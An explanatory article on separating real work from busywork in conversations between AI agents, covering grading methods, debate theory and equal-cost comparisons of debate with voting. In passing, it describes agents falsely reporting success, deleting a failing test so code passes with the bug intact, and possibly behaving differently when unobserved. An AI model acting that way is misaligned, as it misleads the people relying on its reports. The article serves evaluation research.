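# Telling real work from busywork in conversations between AI agents

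## What counts as work in a conversation between AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal in steps, using tools and sending messages. Developers often put several agents on one task and let them talk to one another, hoping they will divide the labour and catch each other's mistakes. The transcript is the full record of the team's messages, tool calls and their results. Much of it may consist of plans, updates and agreements, and fluent text of that kind looks much the same whether or not the agents have done any work.

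In an invented example, a small firm's billing program charges the wrong total whenever an invoice includes a discount. The owner gives the problem to two agents, A and B. They exchange forty messages in which they suggest causes, draw up a plan, compliment each other on it and report success. The owner then compares the program's folder with the previous day's copy and finds that one file has changed. Did the agents do any work?

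### Three questions

That depends on the answers to three smaller questions, and the same forty messages could go with almost any combination of them.

*Did anything change?* The evidence for this is the environment state, meaning the files, database entries, accounts or game world that agents can alter, as an outsider would find them without reading the agents' messages. The owner answered this question by comparing two copies of a folder. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a system that writes programs for checking agents' work, keeps the starting state, the transcript and the final state separate for the same reason. An agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without cancelling it, and only the database shows whether it did. When both the state and the transcript bear on a requirement, *Veritas* goes by the state, even if the transcript contradicts it. A claim of completion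 that the state contradicts is a false success.

*Did the change serve the goal?* Suppose the altered file is a new document called "fix plan", and customers still pay the wrong amount. Or suppose B deleted the automatic test that exposed the wrong totals, so the program now passes all its tests but still has the bug. To rule these cases out, the owner needs a standard from outside the conversation, such as a set of invoices with known correct totals. The standard also has to cover the whole request. If the owner wanted every discounted invoice corrected, three correct ones prove little, because the repair may work for percentage discounts and fail for fixed sums. *DAEDALUS* (2026) includes instructions for grading agents' runs, under which an outcome about a whole group of records counts as met only if there is evidence about the whole group, however many records the agent handled.

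*Did the conversation contribute?* Suppose the file contains a correct and complete repair, but B found the faulty line alone and rewrote it after the third message. The remaining thirty-seven messages discussed a problem that B had already fixed. The answer to the first two questions is yes, but the answer to the third is no for nearly all of the conversation. A only kept the conversation going, so the owner could have hired B alone.

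This last question is harder than the other two because answering it requires knowing what B would have done without A's messages, which no single transcript shows. B may have written "good point, A" and then carried on as before, or used a decisive hint without acknowledging it. Researchers therefore compare runs with and without the messages, or interfere with a run and look for a difference. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025), which uses the term "lazy agent" for a team member that contributes little, interferes inside the model by blocking its access to one step and measuring how far its predictions for the next step shift. The size of the shift indicates how much influence the step had, but not whether the step helped. A's messages would also have had a large influence if they had talked B out of the correct repair.

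Even with a working program, the owner has reason to care who deserves the credit. The third question doesn't matter for today's invoices, but it matters a good deal to whether the firm should pay for two agents next month. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument against the general objection that a win is a win. It argues that an evaluation exists to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and that the same outcome can predict different things depending on how the agent reached it. An agent may fix a bug by understanding it or by copying the repair from the project's version history, and only the first method will work on a new bug.

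### Work that leaves nothing changed

Substantive work is activity that moves the environment state towards the goal *or* improves a decision that someone uses. Activity can therefore be substantive even if it leaves the environment state unchanged. Busywork is activity that looks like work to an observer but does neither. Both terms apply to stretches of activity, not to whole agents or transcripts, so an agent might spend five messages on substantive work and fifteen on busywork.

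Ruling out an option is the simplest example. Say A suspects the tax table is wrong, checks it against twenty old invoices and finds no errors. The check changes no files, but it counts as work if B was about to spend an hour rewriting the table and now looks elsewhere.

Deciding to leave things alone can also be work. If a colleague repaired the billing program last week and the complaint that reached the owner was out of date, the right outcome is to leave the program alone and say so in a short note. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 200 programming tasks built on this pattern. Each task gives an agent a real bug report for code that already contains the accepted repair. The agent should leave the working code unchanged, though it may still edit tests and documentation. In a companion set, the code contains an inadequate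 repair instead, so leaving it alone is a mistake. An empty submission therefore can't be judged without knowing whether the code still needed repair.

Checks on the environment state can also fail in cases like these. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a test from τ-bench, a collection of simulated customer-service tasks, in which a traveller asks for a refund on a flight. The agent should look up the booking, see whether the ticket is refundable and refuse if it is not. A correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, but so does an agent that never looks at the booking and never replies, so a grader that compares only the database before and after will pass both. The grader also needs the transcript to establish whether the agent consulted the booking and answered the customer. Zhang and colleagues' checking programs use the transcript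 for whatever the state cannot show.

Planning is the hardest of these cases to judge, since plans make up so much of what agents write to each other. A plan counts as work if another agent uses it and it doesn't make that agent's decisions worse. If agent B repairs functions in the order given in agent A's plan, the plan contributed to the repair. A plan that B never opens is busywork, however sensible it is, and one that leads B to edit the wrong file isn't substantive work either. Any judgment that a plan or record is busywork is somewhat provisional, because a note that nobody has read by Friday may save another agent a day's work on Monday.

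### Performance without a performer

Writers on agent teams reach readily for the language of the stage. Shekkizhar and Earle (2026), in *Interaction Theater*, use their title phrase for agents that produce text side by side and so create the appearance of a discussion without the exchange of information. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, speaks of "productivity theater", which she finds in human organisations too, and adds that agents have the speed and fluency to produce "the apparatus of work" without understanding its purpose. "Performative" belongs to the same family. (Philosophers of language use that word in almost the opposite sense, for utterances such as promises that do something by being spoken.)

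Applied to agents, the word describes an effect on observers, who read the messages and come away believing that work took place. The definition leaves out whether the agents meant to create that belief, for two good reasons. First, an intention to deceive can't be established from text alone, and Shekkizhar and Earle worked from public posts on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, without access to the models or instructions behind them. Second, there are more ordinary explanations. Shekkizhar and Earle offer two hypotheses: training prepares language models to give a responsive-sounding reply to whatever comes before, and the platform gives agents no shared task and hardly any feedback.

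The way engineers build agents supports the same conclusion. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness, the ordinary computer code that repeatedly calls the model, passes it new information and carries out its tool calls. Suppose the harness in the billing example calls A and B in turn until they reach forty messages. After B repairs the file, the harness keeps calling the models and they keep producing text, quite possibly polite remarks about how well the repair went. The fault is that the harness has no rule for stopping when the work is done, and an owner looking for a slacker would miss it. Some agents may well deceive on purpose, but showing that takes different evidence, such as an agent behaving differently when it has reason to think nobody will check.

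### Where researchers look

Most of the evidence comes from three settings, and the three questions take a different form in each.

Debates over questions are the simplest setting. If the owner had asked only which file contains the bug, and several agents had argued about it, that would have been a multi-agent debate. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) describes the usual procedure. Each agent first answers alone and gives its reasoning. It then reads the other agents' responses and answers again. After a fixed number of rounds, the most common answer wins. Some versions assign roles. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses an evidence reader that can consult the source text, a skeptic that attacks weak reasoning, a verifier that checks the proposed answers and a synthesizer that combines them into one. The approach goes back to *Improving Factuality and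 Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023). It is convenient for research because the agents answer once before they communicate. Taking the most common of those first answers is called majority voting, or self-consistency when one model supplies them all. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) defines voting and debate side by side. Any difference between the vote before the discussion and the vote after it must come from the later rounds.

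Simulated societies are at the other extreme. *Generative Agents* (2023) filled a small virtual town with twenty-five agents that cook breakfast, go to work and chat, and its aim was believable behaviour. *TerraLingua* (2026) places agents on a grid where they can leave written notes for others to read, revise, carry off or destroy, so researchers can track whether anyone uses a note after its author has moved on. Moltbook and the AI Village are loosely related, but they involve real websites and documents instead of a simulated town. The AI Village is a long-running public experiment in which agents share a group chat and have their own computers. These settings often lack an agreed goal, and without one the second question has no clear answer.

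Teams of agents that write software are the case closest to the billing example, and two systems from 2023 set the pattern. *ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) pairs an instructor agent with an assistant agent for each stage of writing a program. *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) arranges five roles, from product manager to tester, in a production line where each role passes documents to the next. Both papers already noted the problem of empty talk. *ChatDev* lists repeated instructions and "fake replies" among the obstacles to productive dialogue. *MetaGPT* warns of "idle chatter" and gives an invented example in which a product manager says hello and an architect asks about lunch. The same exchange would count as a success in the virtual town of *Generative Agents*, where the goal was believable small talk, so whether an exchange is busywork depends on the goal. Software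 also leaves unusually good evidence of work, because anyone can compare the files before and after and run the program.

### Units and measures

A *token* is the unit in which language models read and write text, usually a short word or a piece of a longer one. The cost of a conversation is commonly measured in tokens, and most of it comes from reading. Suppose each of the forty messages is 200 tokens long. Writing them takes 8,000 tokens. But if each agent rereads the whole conversation before every reply, the second message requires reading one earlier message, the third two, and the fortieth thirty-nine, for a total of 780 readings, or 156,000 tokens. A fair test of whether talk helps, called an equal-cost comparison, must therefore give the same budget to a rival that does not communicate, to spend on, say, more independent attempts.

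A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, so that different agents face the same test. The score may come from matching an answer against a key, running tests on a program, or using an *LLM judge*, a language model that reads a transcript or a finished product and grades it. Judges are useful where no answer key exists, but they read the same persuasive text that might mislead a person. The grading instructions in *DAEDALUS* tell the judge to go by visible effects and warn that an agent saying "done" proves nothing by itself.

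Two statistics describe how good a judge or detector is. *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) applies when a detector gives each case a score. If a detector scores transcripts for likely busywork, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen busywork transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen productive one, with ties counting as half. For example, if two busywork transcripts score 0.9 and 0.6 and two productive ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the detector orders three of the four pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.75. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC measures only ranking, so a detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms where busywork is rare.

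*Cohen's kappa* measures how far two raters agree beyond what luck would produce, and researchers often use it to compare an LLM judge with a human reader. If *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agree and *p*ₑ the share on which they would agree by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for anything worse. Correcting for chance can lower the score sharply. Suppose a person and an LLM judge each call 90 of 100 transcripts productive, and they give the same label to 84. Two raters who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases, so kappa is 0.02 / 0.18, or about 0.11. The person and the judge agree on only two cases of busywork, and each flags eight more that the other calls productive.

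## What theory says about when agents' talk can help

Mathematical models show what has to be true for messages between agents to make a difference, but they can't show whether the messages in a particular run did. Most of these models cover debates over questions with one right answer, where each agent has some chance of being right before the discussion and some chance after it.

### Agents that count answers

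Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, proposed a model that several later papers build on. Each agent holds a list of positive numbers, one for each possible answer. An agent with the list (3, 2) gives the first answer with probability 3 / (3 + 2) = 0.6. The numbers are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of representing uncertainty about probabilities. The agent draws a set of probabilities from that distribution and then uses them to draw its answer, so its overall chance of giving the first answer is still 0.6. In each round, every agent gives an answer, reads the answers of its neighbours (the agents it can see, including itself) and, for each answer it reads, adds one to the matching number in its list.

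Suppose five agents all start at (3, 2), the first answer is correct, and everyone reads everyone. On average 5 × 0.6 = 3 of the five answers are correct. Each agent's list grows from a total of 5 to a total of 10, so its expected belief in the right answer after the round is

(3 + 5 × 0.6) / 10 = 0.6.

A particular round can go better or worse than that. If four agents happen to answer correctly, every agent moves up to 0.7, and if only one does, every agent drops to 0.4. The rises and falls cancel when weighted by their probabilities.

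The general proof is just as short. Let *S* be the total of an agent's list and *p* its belief in the right answer, so that the entry for the right answer is *pS*. The agent reads *n* answers. If its neighbours' average belief is also *p*, it expects *np* of those answers to be correct, and its expected new belief is

(*pS* + *np*) / (*S* + *n*) = *p*.

Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. Its expected next value always equals its current value, as with a gambler's money in a fair game. Under these assumptions, further rounds of debate make the average agent neither better nor worse.

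The condition on the neighbours holds when identical agents all read one another, but it can fail when agents differ. For example, if one agent starts at (4, 1) and another at (2, 3), their beliefs in the right answer are 0.8 and 0.4. After they read each other, the expected beliefs are (4 + 1.2) / 7 = 0.74 and (2 + 1.2) / 7 = 0.46. The weaker agent's belief rises and the stronger one's falls, but the average is still 0.6. Choi and colleagues prove that this average is a martingale too, provided that all the agents read one another and their lists have equal totals.

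Debates in this model can still look successful, because they end in a vote. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, and there are only two possible answers, the majority is right 68% of the time even before the agents read each other's answers. After one round of debate, the majority is right slightly less often, about 67% of the time. All five agents have now updated on the same five answers, so an unlucky first round misleads them all. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for this loss. If any two agents' answers have correlation *ρ*, then *N* voters are equivalent to *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent voters. One round in the example produces a correlation of 0.05, which reduces five voters to the equivalent of about 4.2.

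In Choi and colleagues' experiments, the average agent's accuracy did stay nearly flat from round to round on most tests. With one model, however, it fell steadily from 49% to 40% on formal logic, which would be unexpected if the process were neutral.

These agents count answers and ignore reasons, so a careful derivation and a wild guess count equally. An agent that updates this way cannot favour the truth, which makes the neutrality of debate close to an assumption of the model. The theorem is still useful as a description of agents that defer to how many others gave an answer. It also provides a baseline. Anyone who thinks a debate did better has to identify something in it that gave right answers more influence than wrong ones.

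### Shared evidence and private evidence

Another argument does not depend on how agents change their minds. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) asks whether a transcript can contain information about the answer that the agents lacked at the start. The argument rests on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Under this theorem, nothing computed from data, even with the help of random numbers, can contain more information about the world than the data did. For example, sharpening a blurred photograph of a number plate may make it easier to read, but it can't recover a digit that left no trace in the picture.

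Let *Y* be the right answer, *X*ₛ the material that every agent receives, and *X*₁ to *X*ₖ the material that only agent 1, only agent 2 and so on receive. The mutual information I(*Y*; *X* | *Z*) is the amount by which learning *X* reduces uncertainty about *Y*, on average, for someone who already knows *Z*. The agents produce the transcript *H* from their material and from randomness that has nothing to do with the answer, so

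I(*Y*; *H* | *X*ₛ) ≤ I(*Y*; *X*₁, …, *X*ₖ | *X*ₛ).

If every agent receives the same prompt and files, there is no private material, so the right-hand side is zero and the left-hand side must be zero too. An ideal reasoner who already had the prompt and files would learn nothing about the answer from the transcript, however long the agents talked.

When evidence is split between agents, independent voting can't always replace communication, as a three-bit example from Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows. Three agents each see the result of one fair coin toss, written as 0 or 1. The right answer is 1 if an odd number of the three bits are 1, and 0 otherwise (an operation called XOR). An agent that knows only its own bit can do no better than guess, and a vote among a thousand such guesses would be right half the time. Even two agents that pool their bits are still guessing, because the answer also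 depends on the third bit. If all three agents share their bits, they can work out the answer with certainty.

Agents with private evidence can gain from talking, but only if they disclose what they know, combine it and interpret it correctly. They often fail to disclose it. In the split-evidence experiment in *PACE*, all the agents mentioned all of their private evidence on only 6% of the questions.

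*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) applies the same inequality to the choice between a team and a single agent. The messages that team members pass along are functions of the full context, usually shortened ones, so an agent working from the messages can't do better than one that makes the best possible use of the full context. But language models often overlook relevant passages in long or cluttered inputs. A single agent that does this is in effect working from a damaged copy of the context, and the inequality no longer guarantees that it will do at least as well as a team whose members filter the material for one another. Tran and Kiela therefore expected teams to become competitive as the single agent's use of its context got worse. With ordinary contexts and equal reasoning budgets, their single agents matched or beat the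 teams at every budget except the smallest, which was too small for either to reason usefully.

A larger limitation of the information argument, which Sajjadi Mohammadabadi acknowledges, is that it ignores the work of computing an answer from information one already has. A 300-digit number that is the product of two primes already determines those primes, so telling someone the primes adds no information, though it may save them centuries of computing. Real agents have limited computation, and a message can help them by making them think for longer or by giving them a result that is hard to find and easy to check. The inequality therefore implies that when agents share the same evidence, talk is one of several ways to use computation and should be compared with longer individual reasoning and more independent attempts. It doesn't imply that debate loses to voting when both use the same amount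 of computation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates that across the 14 pairings of model and test in *Debate or Vote*, debate scored on average 4.5 percentage points higher than a single answer, while a plain vote scored 7.6 points higher than a single answer.

### Corrections and corruptions

The simplest way to describe what a round of talk does is to count the agents that change their minds in each direction. Let *a* be the chance that a round corrects an agent that was wrong, and *b* the chance that it corrupts one that was right. If a share *p* of the agents' answers is right before the round, the expected change is

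(1 − *p*)*a* − *pb*.

This is positive when *p* is below the threshold *p*\* = *a* / (*a* + *b*) and negative when *p* is above it. With *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.1, the threshold is 0.75. A team that starts at 0.6 gains 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 and loses 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, so it rises to 0.66. A team that starts at 0.8 gains 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 and loses 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so it falls to 0.78. In both teams, a wrong agent is three times as likely to be corrected as a right agent is to be corrupted, but discussion helps the weaker team and harms the stronger one because the stronger team has more right answers to lose.

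Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, who derives this threshold, also shows that each round multiplies a team's distance from it by 1 − *a* − *b*, which is 0.6 here. The weaker team goes from 0.6 to 0.66, 0.70 and 0.72, the stronger one goes from 0.8 to 0.78 and 0.77, and both approach 0.75. In Choi and colleagues' model, by contrast, the rates vary with the agents' beliefs so that the threshold always equals the team's current level.

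Constant rates are a strong assumption. An agent that is wrong alone among four correct colleagues is presumably more likely to be corrected than one whose colleagues all share its mistake. Talk may therefore correct isolated errors on easy questions but spread common errors on hard ones, and a team's average can hide this difference.

The threshold also concerns the accuracy of the average agent, not of the team's vote. Five agents who are each right 60% of the time already reach 68% by majority vote without talking. A round of talk that raises each agent to 66% could raise the vote to 78% if their mistakes stayed independent. If the talk instead led them to give identical answers every time, the vote would be right only 66% of the time, which is worse than the 68% they reached without talking.

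Outside feedback raises the threshold much more than a better discussion is likely to. Suppose a change of answer takes effect only if it passes a test that accepts 90% of right changes and 10% of wrong ones. Then *a* falls from 0.3 to 0.27 and *b* from 0.1 to 0.01, so the threshold rises from 0.75 to 0.96. The team at 0.8 now improves to about 0.85.

Choi and colleagues estimated the upper limit of such filtering by letting any agent that reached the right answer keep it for the rest of the debate, which requires an answer key. This raised average accuracy after five rounds from 71% to 83%. A version without the key, in which agents adopted the previous round's majority answer 30% of the time, reached 76%, just below the 77% from a vote with no debate.

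### Ways of giving the truth more pull

Several groups have proposed mechanisms that would give right answers more weight without an outside test. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, each answer comes with a confidence score, and agents add that score to their lists instead of adding one. Take the five agents at (3, 2) again, and suppose three answer correctly with confidence 0.8 and two wrongly with confidence 0.4. Their new belief in the correct answer is (3 + 2.4) / (5 + 3.2) = 0.66, whereas plain counting would have left it at 0.6. The paper proves that the expected belief rises over the rounds if confident answers are right more often than hesitant ones.

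That condition matters because language models tend to be overconfident when they are wrong. The researchers therefore trained their agents to report their confidence accurately and to take account of one another's. They also started each debate from a deliberately varied set of answers, which doesn't change how the agents update their answers but makes it more likely that at least one agent starts with the right one. With both changes, one small model scored 93.2% on school mathematics problems, compared with 90.8% for a majority vote, and 61.9% on formal logic, compared with 54.8%. Accurate confidence explains only part of the improvement. A version with the varied start and similar training, but no reward for accurate confidence, scored 60.3% on the logic questions, though it fell below the majority vote on mathematics.

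Liu and colleagues add a term for private critique, the judgment an agent forms from the others' reasoning beyond counting their answers. An agent at (3, 2) might read five answers, of which it expects three to be right, and then add two counts of its own. If it divides those two in proportion to its existing belief, 1.2 go to the right answer and its expected belief stays at 0.6. If its critique is good enough to put 1.6 there, its expected belief rises to (3 + 3 + 1.6) / 12 = 0.63. The same advantage raises its belief less in later rounds because the total count keeps growing. Meanwhile, the agents' answers become more alike, which weakens the vote. Together, these effects would explain why debates often improve for a round or two and then decline.

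Liu and colleagues tried to strengthen this kind of critique by having models practise on pairs of their own conflicting solutions. On four sets of mathematics problems, a round of debate with the largest model they tried scored 0.6 points below a vote before the training and 4.9 points above a vote after it.

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, go further and prove that debate can do better than the vote. In their model, a hidden concept, roughly a way of understanding the question, lies behind the agents' responses. Each agent treats the others' responses as evidence about which concept is true, and weighs each response by how much more likely it would be under one concept than another. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) discuss this model alongside that of Choi and colleagues in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided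 Adaptive Debate*.

A good argument can then outweigh several poor ones. Suppose four agents give vague responses that each favour the wrong concept by 1.5 to 1, and a fifth gives a derivation that favours the right concept by 10 to 1. A vote would go four to one for the wrong concept, but an agent that started undecided and multiplied the odds would favour the right one by 10 / 1.5⁴, or about 2 to 1.

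Apart from some technical conditions, the proof needs two main assumptions. At least one agent must start with a response that fits the true concept better than it fits any other, and the responses must be independent of one another once the concept is fixed. The independence assumption looks doubtful for copies of one model, which tend to share their mistakes. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025), which analyses debate in the same terms, concludes that correlated responses can entrench a shared misconception. The agents must also be able to tell a strong derivation from a weak one, an ability that the counting model leaves out.

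Yoa and colleagues think the two theories are compatible, since one describes agents in symmetrical positions and the other describes a group in which one agent has a much better response. They built a system based on this view, in which a lead agent first answers alone, then consults other agents one at a time only when the probabilities behind its answer suggest low confidence. The system matched the accuracy of full multi-agent methods while using about 1.3 times as many tokens as a single agent.

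### What to look for in a transcript

These results give the owner of the billing program a reason to find out what each agent could see before reading what they wrote. If only A had the customers' complaints, A's message that the totals go wrong for fixed-sum discounts may have given B information it could not have discovered. If both agents could open the same folder, the message may have saved B some searching, and the owner could ask whether B would have found the problem with as little work alone. A message can also be indispensable even if nothing changes straight after it. In the XOR example, the first two bits don't help the recipient until the third arrives.

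Outside feedback is easier to spot because it appears in the transcript as a tool result, such as a failed test or a recalculated invoice. The main thing to check is whether an agent changed course after the result came in. Agreement from another agent that has read the same files is much weaker support, and phrases that express agreement are weaker still. During the training described in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, agents began to ignore one another and just output an answer. The researchers responded by rewarding phrases such as "I agree" and "but I think", so those phrases in the resulting debates are poor evidence that any agent was persuaded.

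A test of whether discussion helps should count both the answers that change from wrong to right and those that change from right to wrong, using a standard of correctness from outside the conversation. Suppose agents ignore every message and answer afresh each round, with a 60% chance of being right. Out of 100 answers, on average 40 start wrong, and 24 of those become right in the next round. Someone who counted only these corrections would credit discussion with 24 successes, even though 24 of the 60 answers that started right also became wrong. Even if corrections outnumber new errors, the gain might come from the extra attempt rather than the messages, so the test also needs a comparison run in which the agents answer again without reading any messages.

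## Debate against voting and single agents at equal cost

Five agents that debate for three rounds make fifteen calls to a language model. If their final answer is right more often than one quick answer from the same model, the improvement may come from the discussion or from the fourteen extra calls. A majority vote can also raise accuracy without any discussion, so beating one quick answer doesn't show that the agents' messages helped. A fair comparison has to give the single agent or the vote as much computation as the debate.

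### How many answers a debate could have bought

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for the size of that budget. Suppose one independent answer costs *c* tokens for the prompt and *ℓ* for the reply. A debate among *K* agents over *T* rounds, counting the first round in which they answer alone, makes *KT* calls at *c* + *ℓ* tokens each. From the second round on, each agent also reads the latest replies of its *K* − 1 colleagues, which adds (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*ℓ* tokens. Dividing the total by the cost of one answer gives the number of independent answers the debate could have bought:

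*k* = *KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*,

where *r* = *ℓ* / (*c* + *ℓ*) is the reply's share of the cost of an answer. With five agents, two rounds and *r* = 0.5, this is 10 + 1 × 5 × 4 × 0.5 = 20. A vote among five answers may look like a fair rival because both sides have five agents, but the debate could have paid for four times as many.

The gap widens quickly in longer debates. Five agents who debate for five rounds use as many tokens as 65 independent answers, or 150 if they reread every earlier round instead of just the latest one.

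Tokens are only one measure of the resources a method uses. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also lists thinking tokens, money, waiting time, the number of independent attempts and the use of outside tools. How two methods compare can depend on the measure. For example, a system can generate twenty independent answers at once, but each round of a debate has to wait for the one before, so a debate that uses the same number of tokens usually takes longer.

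A comparison can be informative even if the token budgets don't match exactly. If a debate loses to a method that used fewer tokens, giving that method more tokens would be unlikely to change the result. If a debate wins, the result shows a benefit from communication only if the other method had at least as many tokens available.

### Voting on the debaters' own first answers

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Choi and colleagues compared a vote on five agents' first answers with a vote after the same agents had debated. The first vote requires no extra computation because the debate already produces those answers.

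The seven tests had between 100 and 300 questions each and covered arithmetic, school mathematics, professional medicine, formal logic, common sense, choosing the most likely continuation of a passage, and picking the more helpful and less harmful of two texts. The agents ran on two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and debated for two, three or five rounds after their first answers.

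Across the 14 pairings of model and test, accuracy averaged 67.0% for single runs, 71.5% for two rounds of debate in which every agent read all the others, and 74.7% for the vote without debate. Debate therefore beat single runs but scored about three points below the vote. With *r* = 0.5, the formula estimates the workload of these debates as equivalent to at least 35 answers, compared with five for the vote.

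Between the second round and the fifth, the average score fell from 73.8% to 70.5% with Qwen and from 69.3% to 67.6% with Llama. A version in which a central agent combined all the agents' replies did even worse, scoring 65.5% with Qwen and 60.9% with Llama after two rounds, lower than single runs of the same models.

About half of the three-point average loss comes from one pairing, Qwen on arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the debate 76%. Without that pairing, the average loss is 1.6 points. The debate scored higher than the vote on six of the 14 pairings, by 0.8 to 2.7 points. These leads are small (two questions out of 126 on formal logic with Qwen), and the debate had a much larger budget, so they don't show whether talk helped on those tests.

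A follow-up tested a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, on school mathematics. Single runs scored 75.7%, the debate 94.0% and the vote 94.3%. Comparing the debate only with single runs would therefore greatly overstate the benefit of discussion, since asking several times and taking a vote raised the score just as much. The single runs also scored lower than those of the smaller Qwen model, which reached 87.1%, so something other than mathematical ability was probably holding the larger model back, perhaps the answer format or the limit of 512 tokens per reply.

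Choi and colleagues also gave the agents different roles. On medical questions, a team that included a doctor, a psychologist and a programmer scored 84.2% after two rounds of debate and 82.4% by voting, a difference of five questions out of 272. On school mathematics, a team with a different set of roles scored 80.3% after debating and 93.7% by voting.

### A vote with as many tokens as the debate

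Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran a smaller experiment that gave the vote a token budget closer to the debate's. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, for three rounds. The experiment also collected 16 independent answers to each question and measured the accuracy of votes among one to 16 of them. The debate could then be compared with a vote that used a similar number of tokens.

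The debate scored 56.7%, 1.5 points below the voting curve. The 95% confidence interval runs from 6.5 points below to 3.5 points above, so the experiment doesn't establish that voting is better, but a debate advantage of more than 3.5 points is unlikely. The comparison slightly favored the debate, which used as many tokens as 22 answers, while the pool had only 16. Extending the pool to 24 answers widened the gap to 2.6 points.

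A second communicating system, *mixture of agents*, did clearly worse. In this system, several agents answer, and a further call to the model reads and combines their answers. It scored 7.2 points below the curve, with an interval from 11.8 to 2.8 points below.

After debate, all five agents agreed on a wrong answer on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. Stopping after the first round and voting would have used 78% fewer tokens and lowered accuracy by an estimated 0.8 points, a difference not statistically distinguishable from zero.

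### How many published wins survive

To find out whether results like these are typical, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi collected 516 results for multi-agent systems from nine studies. Five of the studies, including that of Choi and colleagues, compared the same systems with both one quick answer and several independent answers, giving 318 pairs of comparisons. The multi-agent system beat the quick answer in 123 pairs, but in 53 of those it did not beat the several independent answers.

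The change of baseline doesn't explain all 53 reversals. Assuming a moderate correlation between the two systems' results, only about 15 of the original wins were large enough to distinguish from chance. Most of the others were too small to show a benefit even against the quick answer. The 70 remaining wins aren't all evidence that communication helps, because many of the sampled baselines had smaller or unreported budgets.

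On average, the multi-agent systems scored 5.1 points below alternatives that sampled several answers and 1.2 points below alternatives given the same amount of a resource, such as thinking tokens. The second figure comes from only two studies, which used different tasks and models from the rest, so the smaller gap doesn't establish that careful matching favours multi-agent systems.

The nine studies are also a poor guide to how often teams help in general, because six of them set out to check other people's claims sceptically and one contributes 180 of the 516 results. Papers that introduce new systems have the opposite bias. The paper that introduced one method in the collection reported an average gain of 8.9 points over its chosen rivals, but a later audit found an average loss of 2.4 points.

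### One agent that thinks for longer

Voting is one way to use a debate's budget without communication. Another is to let a single agent reason for longer. Tran and Kiela (April 2026) compared the two on questions that require a chain of facts, such as a film's director, then the director's birthplace, then the river that runs through it. Half of their comparisons used FRAMES, a set of such questions, and half used the four-step questions from MuSiQue, a harder set.

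The comparison gave each method the same budget of *thinking tokens*, which a model uses for intermediate reasoning. This count leaves out prompts and final answers, so agents can read one another's messages without using up the budget, which favours the teams. In the debate, two agents shared the budget, answered separately and criticised each other, and a further model call produced the final answer. In the *sequential* team, a planner divided the question into steps and each worker passed its result to the next. The table gives average accuracy across four models and both sets of questions.

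| Thinking budget (tokens) | Single agent | Debate | Sequential team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% | 36.4% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% | 37.6% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% | 37.9% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% | 38.9% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% | 38.6% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 38.7% |

Debate led by eight points at the smallest budget, 100 tokens, and trailed slightly at every other. There are two reasons to distrust that lead. A budget of 100 tokens was too small for useful reasoning, so the comparison there doesn't really test how best to use reasoning tokens. The lead also came mostly from two of the four models. The averages imply that debate led by about 14 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and by about two with Qwen3-30B and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

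The Gemini models' budgets were also the hardest to control. A single Gemini agent tends to stop reasoning well before it reaches its limit, while a team makes several calls and reasons a little in each. With the same limit of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash used between 217 and 286 on average when it worked alone, depending on whether it and the team got the question right, and about twice as many in the sequential team. Telling a single agent to list ambiguities and possible interpretations before answering raised the average score at the smallest budget from 29.0% to 33.7%, more than halfway to the debate's score.

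In one exception that lasted beyond the smallest budget, debate with Gemini 2.5 Pro scored three to five points above the ordinary single agent on the harder questions at every budget from 1,000 tokens up. Tran and Kiela treat these results as statistical ties. The single agent with the longer instructions closed much of the gap and matched debate at 2,000 tokens.

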